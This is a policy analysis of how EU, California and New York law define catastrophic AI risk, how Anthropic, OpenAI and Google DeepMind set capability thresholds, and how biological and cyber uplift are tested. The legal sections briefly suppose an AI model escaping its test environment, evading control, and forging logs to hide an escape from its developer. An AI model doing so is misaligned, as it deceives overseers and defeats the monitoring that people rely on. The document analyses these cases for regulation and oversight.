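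| Case | EU | California, and New York from 2027 | New York's bill of 2025 | AISI research area (no legal force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | Yes, CBRN | Yes, if more than 50 casualties are foreseeable and the help goes beyond public information | Yes, if it leads to at least 100 casualties and meets the conditions for human misuse | Dual-use science |
| $2 billion cyberattack | Yes, cyber offence | Only if the model acted unsupervised or evaded control, and over $1 billion is property loss | Yes if the model acted unsupervised; arguable if it helped a human hacker | Cyber misuse |
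| Election manipulation | Yes, harmful manipulation | No | No | Human influence |
| Harmless escape | Yes as a risk; no as a "serious incident" | Perhaps as a risk; usually not as a reportable incident | Not a critical harm; probably a "safety incident" | Autonomous systems |

All the legal definitions cover a terrorist who uses a model to create a pathogen, but they differ on accidents. The EU code covers CBRN accidents as well as attacks. The US state definitions require a weapon, so they would probably not cover a case where a model helped a laboratory create a dangerous virus for legitimate research and the virus then leaked.

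The EU code has no minimum loss, so the two billion dollars lost in the cyberattack are only evidence that the attack was large. In California, the issues are who was in charge of the attack and what kinds of loss make up the total. If 1.2 billion of it was a fall in the victim's share price, the remaining 800 million is below the threshold. Lost sales are harder to classify, because SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which doesn't settle whether a day's missing revenue is a loss of property. New York's older text used the phrase "rights in money or property", which looks wider. That text also treated a model's unsupervised conduct as a possible route to critical harm if it would amount to aiding a crime, so a prosecutor might have argued that it covered a model helping a human hacker.

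The words "single incident" could matter even more. Forty attacks that each cost 50 million dollars add up to two billion, but none comes near the threshold alone. SB 53's definitions do not include "incident", so it is unclear whether forty attacks by the same model in one week would count as a single incident.

**The election.** In the EU, a signatory has to assess the risk of election manipulation because the code specifies it, even if nobody would die or lose money. A developer that has not signed the code could argue under Article 3 that the risk is not specific to the frontier, because older models write propaganda just as well. The reply would be that the newest models can hold long, personalised conversations with each voter, which the code mentions as a form of manipulation. California's rules would not cover the case, both because a distorted election is neither a casualty nor a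 loss of property and because persuasion is not among the listed events. Even if the campaign led to a riot with 60 serious injuries, it would count only if the model had also done something on the list, such as evading its user's control.

Each of these laws distinguishes a risk, which concerns what might happen, from an incident, which has happened. Under the EU code, the harmless escape is evidence about loss of control, and the developer must consider such near misses when it identifies risks, if the rules already apply to the model at that stage. The escape is not a "serious incident" under Article 3, which requires an outcome such as a death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure.

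California's SB 53 includes evading control in its list of catastrophic events, but only if it makes more than 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss foreseeable. That depends on what else the model can do. A model that can also break into hospital computer systems is more worrying than one that can only leave its test environment. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have to report a model that forged its logs to hide an escape during an ordinary coding test, but not if the test was designed to see whether it would forge them.

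The legislature chose this result. According to the committee's analysis, one of the changes that narrowed the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. New York's 2025 bill originally did not require anyone to be hurt. Its definition of a "safety incident" included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the escape of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced that definition with California's.

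### The disagreement over narrow and broad definitions

The main argument for a closed list with numbers is that developers can predict what it covers. A company can read SB 53 and conclude that it need not assess election manipulation. But the numbers specify only how large the harm must be. A 1 in 100 chance of an attack that seriously injures 60 people has an expected toll of 0.6 injuries, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million has an expected toll of 10 deaths. Both attacks are large enough for SB 53, but the definition gives no minimum probability, so the developer has to judge whether either risk is "material". It also has to judge what is foreseeable and what counts as a material contribution.

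The trade association NetChoice made a similar complaint about New York's bill. Its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) called standards such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonably foreseeable" misuse "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with almost unlimited uses. Hedger argued that developers cannot predict every misuse, and that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds.

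Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, examined the same definitions in *RTFB the RAISE Act* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The bill covered a harm only if it caused mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, involved a weapon or an autonomous crime, and, where a person caused it, was one the developer could reasonably have prevented. He thought a developer whose case met all these conditions had clearly made a serious mistake.

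Mowshowitz's argument is stronger on the 2025 text. The three conditions for human misuse already answered much of the carmaker argument, because a developer was not responsible for conduct it could not reasonably have foreseen. Hedger is right that "reasonable" has little settled meaning for frontier models. Courts routinely use the word in negligence cases, but they can usually compare a defendant's conduct with the established practices of a trade, and frontier developers have few. The amendments made this problem less serious for developers by dropping the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk, but did not remove it, since "foreseeable" and "material" are still in the text.

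Closed definitions also miss harm that is spread thinly across many people. If unsupervised AI agents stole $2,000 from each of a million people, the total would be $2 billion. Theft is on California's list, but if each theft is a separate incident, none is large enough to meet the state's definition. The EU's definition avoids this problem because it concerns effects that spread at scale.

A broad definition can also take in a new kind of harm without an amendment, but it leaves developers less sure of their duties. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter saw this problem and, in a statement published with the final text, urged the Commission to make clear that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had written the chapter assuming that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. A long, open-ended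 search for risks is a reasonable demand on a company with a large safety team, but it would be a much heavier burden on companies with smaller teams if dozens more passed the compute threshold.

The code requires every signatory to include the four specified risks and sets an open procedure for identifying others, which limits the uncertainty to what else should be included. This seems better than a closed list or a general definition alone, although it gives the developer the first say on whether a harm such as damage to mental health counts.

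The most serious omission from California's catastrophic risk law is probably AI assistance to human hackers. The law covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own but not one that teaches a person to do it, although it makes no such distinction for biological weapons. This gap is harder to justify than the omission of election manipulation, which lawmakers can defend because it is hard to measure and close to protected speech.

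## How companies set the capability thresholds

California's SB 53 uses a casualty count and the EU code describes four kinds of harm in detail, but neither specifies how capable a model must be before its developer has to add safeguards or hold it back. Developers decide that themselves. Only Executive Order 14409 gives a decision of this kind to a government body.

### From the Seoul commitments to law

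Companies agreed to set thresholds before any law required them to. In May 2024 the UK and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would itself consider a risk "intolerable". Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

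Governments also intended to set thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds.

The EU code turned the companies' promise into a procedure. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory defines "systemic risk tiers", levels defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached, so that the developer always has a further threshold to watch for. The signatory also writes acceptance criteria, which state how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If a risk fails the criteria, the signatory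 must reduce it before going ahead. The code doesn't set any tiers itself, so one company could set its biological tier at helping an undergraduate and another at helping someone with a doctorate, and both would comply if they could justify the choice.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, along with its safeguards, internal governance and use of outside assessors. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not require the thresholds to be sensible. Developers therefore have a legal reason to promise little, since they could face a penalty for missing a strict threshold once but would comply if they set a very lax one and kept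 to it.

Two of the largest developers now keep their legal commitments in documents separate from their other safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four harms specified in the EU code. OpenAI (2026) described it in May as showing how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go further. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and the EU code, and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 53 holds a developer to the framework it publishes under that law, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably isn't covered.

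### Who signed the EU code

The list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains the tiers, so xAI took on the same duty to set thresholds as the others, but it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

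Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If a Meta model is in the systemic-risk class, Meta must therefore persuade the AI Office that its own method of assessing and reducing the risks is adequate.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still working under the code in 2026. OpenAI names it in its May framework, and Anthropic names it in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. A system card is the report a developer issues with a new model.

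### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July; the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April; and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It condenses their wording.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon | High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
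| Cyber | No threshold in this policy | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or automates any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
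| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside review | Compulsory in one situation | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |

Reaching a threshold has different consequences at each company. At OpenAI, a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its capability levels. For the AI research levels, it also calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use.

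Anthropic's lower biological threshold requires classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), vetted access for trusted users and continued searches for jailbreaks. At the higher threshold, protections at least as strong must cover more kinds of use, and Anthropic commits to identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and advising policymakers on them. At the AI research threshold, the company would take on ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of its own AI development and have its published risk reports reviewed externally.

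The doubling in Anthropic's research threshold refers to progress in AI as a whole. If developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this.

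Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, although the company tests its models' hacking skills and blocks some requests. As a signatory of the EU code, it still has a legal duty to set tiers for cyber offence.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rival models are creating similar risks anyway.

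Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Crossing a biological threshold never triggers this requirement, but the trust can ask for a review of any report. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details.

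### What the companies have changed

The largest change so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with Version 3.0. Version 2.2 was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 instead lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, along with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that developers face a collective action problem, because if a careful one paused and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

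Anthropic still says it will delay development in two cases. The first is if it has a clear lead with a model above the AI research threshold and can't yet show that the risk is contained. The second is if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. These promises are still hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which contained no exception for what competitors do.

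Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies hurry to build the protections they had said they needed to train a model safely. A policy that lets companies proceed without those protections puts less pressure on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, nevertheless concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

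Ten months earlier, OpenAI had said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The framework's conditions include a public acknowledgement and OpenAI's own assessment that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

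The same revision dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. The company said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, and pointed out that the first version of the framework had reserved its top level for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see how the harm from such a model would not be severe. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI returned to the subject in its 2026 governance framework, which has tiers for manipulation because the EU code requires them.

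Some seemingly minor revisions determine the outcome for particular models. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders under a state's control, from the threats its main security standard had to withstand. It argued that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards and much less from a few employees stealing a model. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4.

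The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company wrote a new threshold two weeks later, clarified it in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays on its old trend because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue.

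Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3. He objects strongly to the company's decision that it had not crossed the threshold. But faster research is not the same as a doubling in the growth of capabilities, and METR (2026) itself thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate the work. Anthropic's position is consistent with the wording of its threshold. The problem is that Anthropic had rewritten the disputed part of that wording four months earlier.

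### One decision in full: Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. To reach CB-2, a model must let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do work, from design to release, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date keeps the standard from drifting, because a model only slightly better than last month's could still be far more useful than anything available in 2023.

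Anthropic's models had been close to the higher threshold, CB-2, since June 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. On 1 September, the company placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

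Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, mostly based on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. The judgement about Opus 5.5 therefore rested mainly on an uncertain judgement about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use.

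In November Anthropic had new evidence on Mythos 5.2, reported in the system card, whose central passages Mowshowitz quotes. Participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the rare-earth scenario 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is about two working days, so the model seems to have cut the time by a factor of about seven.

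Mythos 5.2 stayed below CB-2 because the quality of its work was too low. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature with only a shallow connection to the problem or overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but a poor judge of what was new and which technical details mattered.

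Anthropic made several judgements to get from this evidence to its decision. It gave the low feasibility scores more weight than the time saved, which follows from a threshold about replacing experts rather than speeding them up. It treated harmless research as a fair stand-in for work on weapons. It also had to decide how to interpret the "significant operational issues" that the teams reported, which sometimes involved the product or its tools and not necessarily the model. A determined attacker might fix such problems, in which case the exercise understated what the model could do.

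Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but he objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. A feasibility score of 5 or 8 might have been enough, or no score might have been enough without better judgement as well. Publishing the required score beforehand would make the decision easier to check, although a company might then have to follow a score that later looked wrong.

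MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the determination depended heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of, on designing RNA sequences, had appeared in May. Anthropic released three models with system cards between 1 September and 9 November, and slow human studies are difficult to repeat properly at that pace.

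*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* raises a different problem. Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though it said the models were below the threshold for such weapons. That was cautious, but the company made the decision in a grey area that the policy has no rule for. The article proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks.

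It is also unclear how much a finding of CB-2 would have changed. Anthropic's own plan for that level is largely to extend existing protections to more uses, which it had already begun to do. The much tougher response, security that can resist well-resourced attackers, is among the industry-wide recommendations. Safeguards can also change while the threshold stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

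### Should developers set their own thresholds?

Developers know the most about their models, and early thresholds are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. Correcting the same threshold would have taken much longer if a legislature had written it into a statute.

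Developers can also act faster than any regulator currently does. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evaluations were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before.

Companies' access to their own models is a weaker argument for letting them set the thresholds than it used to be, since government testers now study some models before release. Knowing a model well also doesn't settle how much risk the public should bear. A company's biologists can estimate how many more people could make a pathogen with the model's help, but whether that number is acceptable is as much a political question as a scientific one.

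The executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold have a conflict of interest, because they are also responsible for the revenue they would lose by holding it back. Anthropic has responded with internal checks: the trust, channels for staff to report violations anonymously, and a rule that at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports. Companies sometimes report against their own interest, as OpenAI did with Astra, but outside checks on these decisions are limited. METR's work on Opus 5.5 was unpaid, and the agreement let Anthropic review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR (2026) stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

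Thresholds that companies set themselves are also difficult to compare. OpenAI measures a novice's biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic's standard for novel weapons uses the AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A model that gives every researcher as much help as a good mid-career assistant would reach "High" at OpenAI but could remain well short of Anthropic's only threshold for AI research. If each company announced that its latest model was below its thresholds, a minister could not tell which model was closer to being dangerous. Defenders can reply that the science is young and that different approaches help to find out what works, but this justifies differences in the tests better than differences in how much harm each company is prepared to accept.

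Vague wording causes a related problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version better organised than the previous one, but considered it a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards did not say how confident the company had to be that they worked.

Companies' freedom to revise their own thresholds makes self-definition flexible but also unreliable. Public change logs and SB 53's duty to justify changes help, but neither stops a company from moving a threshold that its next model is about to cross. Anthropic concedes much of this in its policy. It writes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

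## How dangerous capabilities are tested, and the role of independent evaluators

Nobody can directly test whether an AI model crosses a threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon, because no responsible tester would let novices try. Testers instead use a harmless substitute task and infer the threat from the result. The best-documented example is the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI models.

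### From a harm to a test

Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and where they would get stuck without help. Hong and colleagues modeled a person with almost no laboratory experience who works alone and wants to build a virus from its known genetic sequence.

Next, the testers choose tasks. This team picked five laboratory tasks that such a person would have to master: using a pipette accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and the team kept the tasks unconnected so that they would not form a recipe. This made the trial safe but less like the threat, because participants never had to buy materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps.

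The third step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Participants in the trial had four hours of training in how to prompt the models, then used them without safety classifiers. The EU code, as published by the European Commission, requires testers to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could. They can do this with more computing time, better prompts or further training of the model. They must also give the model the kind of tools it will have in real products.

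The staff who scored the participants' samples did not know which group each sample came from. The team had fixed most of the pass marks in advance, but after the trial it cut the one for virus production to a fifth of its original level because it had given participants too little DNA to reach the target. The team did not yet know who was in which group, so it could not have deliberately favoured either one.

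In automated tests, the score also depends on how many attempts count. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10 per cent of attempts. It will average 10 per cent if the tester scores single attempts, but its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent, if the tester allows 16 attempts and counts any success as a pass. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists tests of both kinds. AISI averages single attempts on its cyber ranges, while OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each of its own ranges. Allowing 16 attempts better represents an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while scoring single attempts is more realistic if the first failure would alert the defender.

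Finally, evaluators need a rule for deciding whether a score indicates a dangerous capability. Hong and colleagues preregistered a statistical test of whether access to models increased success at all, but the test did not define how large an increase would be too much. Developers had long used a simpler rule. If a model did worse than human experts on biology questions, they took that as evidence against serious danger. One of the people who ran the trial explains in an essay for METR (2026) that this rule no longer works, because models now beat the experts on most of these question sets.

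### Question sets, cyber ranges and uplift trials

| | Question sets | Simulated cyber ranges | Human uplift trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The model answers fixed questions | The model attacks a mock network | People attempt a task, some with the model and some without |
| What it can show | Whether the model has the relevant knowledge | Whether the model can link many steps into a complete attack | Whether the model changes what people achieve |
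| What it cannot show | Whether anyone could act on the answers | Whether the attack would beat active defenders, or how much the model would help a human | What other people, or later models, would achieve |

Developers rely heavily on question sets because they are quick to rerun on each new model. But a high score is difficult to interpret. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers. Models may also have seen the answers in training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI test that avoids this problem by using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model has to estimate whether each experiment supported a hypothesis.

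Cyber ranges come closer to a real attack because one mistake can block all the later steps. Testers often give partial credit based on the number of steps completed, to distinguish a model that fails near the start from one that fails just before the end.

Only an uplift trial measures uplift directly, and results from tasks done at a computer have differed greatly from those in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

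### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates and about half from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

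Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
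| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A "typical" task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The result in the first row is consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise it from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate because the team had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

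The other rows suggest a modest benefit. P is the probability of a difference at least this favourable to the models if they had no effect. For the cell-culture task, P is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 when everyone is included. It is below the cut-off among people who attended regularly, but leaving out those who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The pooled estimate combines all five tasks in a statistical model that the team added after seeing how few people had finished. People with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

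*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a fivefold increase, but the result offers much less reassurance to a regulator worried about a doubling.

The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

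 Nor did heavier users of the models do better at cell culture than lighter ones.

The trial's main limitation is that the models it used are all now well behind the frontier. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The result is therefore a baseline for mid-2025 and is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model released in late 2026.

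*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations, suggests that this matters. It studied the DNA assembly task, which starts with a choice that people can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right DNA fragments. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and according to their notebooks, only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

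So bad advice from the models explains part of the failure that observers had attributed to poor manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41 per cent is an upper estimate because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work. Repeating the trial with newer models would settle the question, but nobody has yet published such a repeat.

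### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI examined the two skills separately in June and found much stronger evidence for a leap in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

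Observers who had thought the two models equal had often looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. Even the maximum can be a matter of judgement. In one test, the designers thought only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws could be exploited in the way the test required, so Epoch AI treated 65 per cent as a perfect score.

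The best models had nearly reached the maximum score on every public test of finding flaws, so Epoch AI turned to records from 21 notable organisations. The number of serious vulnerabilities in those records was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. A good part of the rise may have come from people searching harder, because Anthropic had offered up to 100 million dollars in credits for using Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

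### When tests and experts disagree

Before the biology trial was published, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its result. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the trial's participants would succeed without models and 27 per cent with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, gave median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, the furthest from the actual result.

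The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many beginners would succeed without any help. But their two medians imply that models would raise success by a factor of about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42. With only 17 virologists, the match could be luck.

After the result, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their answer. This small change seems reasonable, since the trial covered one route to harm and one generation of models. Some specialists still doubt that attackers' inexperience protects the public. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

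With Mythos Preview, the disagreement was reversed. The tests showed a jump, but the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, saw "no evidence" that the model found problems better than earlier tools had. It had found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, rated it as good as elite security researchers. These views conflict less than they seem to, because most of the tests measured exploitation, while the maintainer was judging discovery in code that earlier AI tools had already searched.

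An official who relied only on the tests would have underestimated the biological risk if the specialists are right, or overestimated it if the only tests available were question sets. Neither test results nor specialists' judgments are consistently more cautious, so it matters who decides which to rely on.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose a model attempts an attack 20 times and never succeeds. The true success rate could still be well above zero. To find the upper bound, take the highest rate p at which 20 failures in a row would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

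(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 14 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the tester would need 299 attempts without a success. An attacker might well make that many, and at a true success rate of 1 per cent, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

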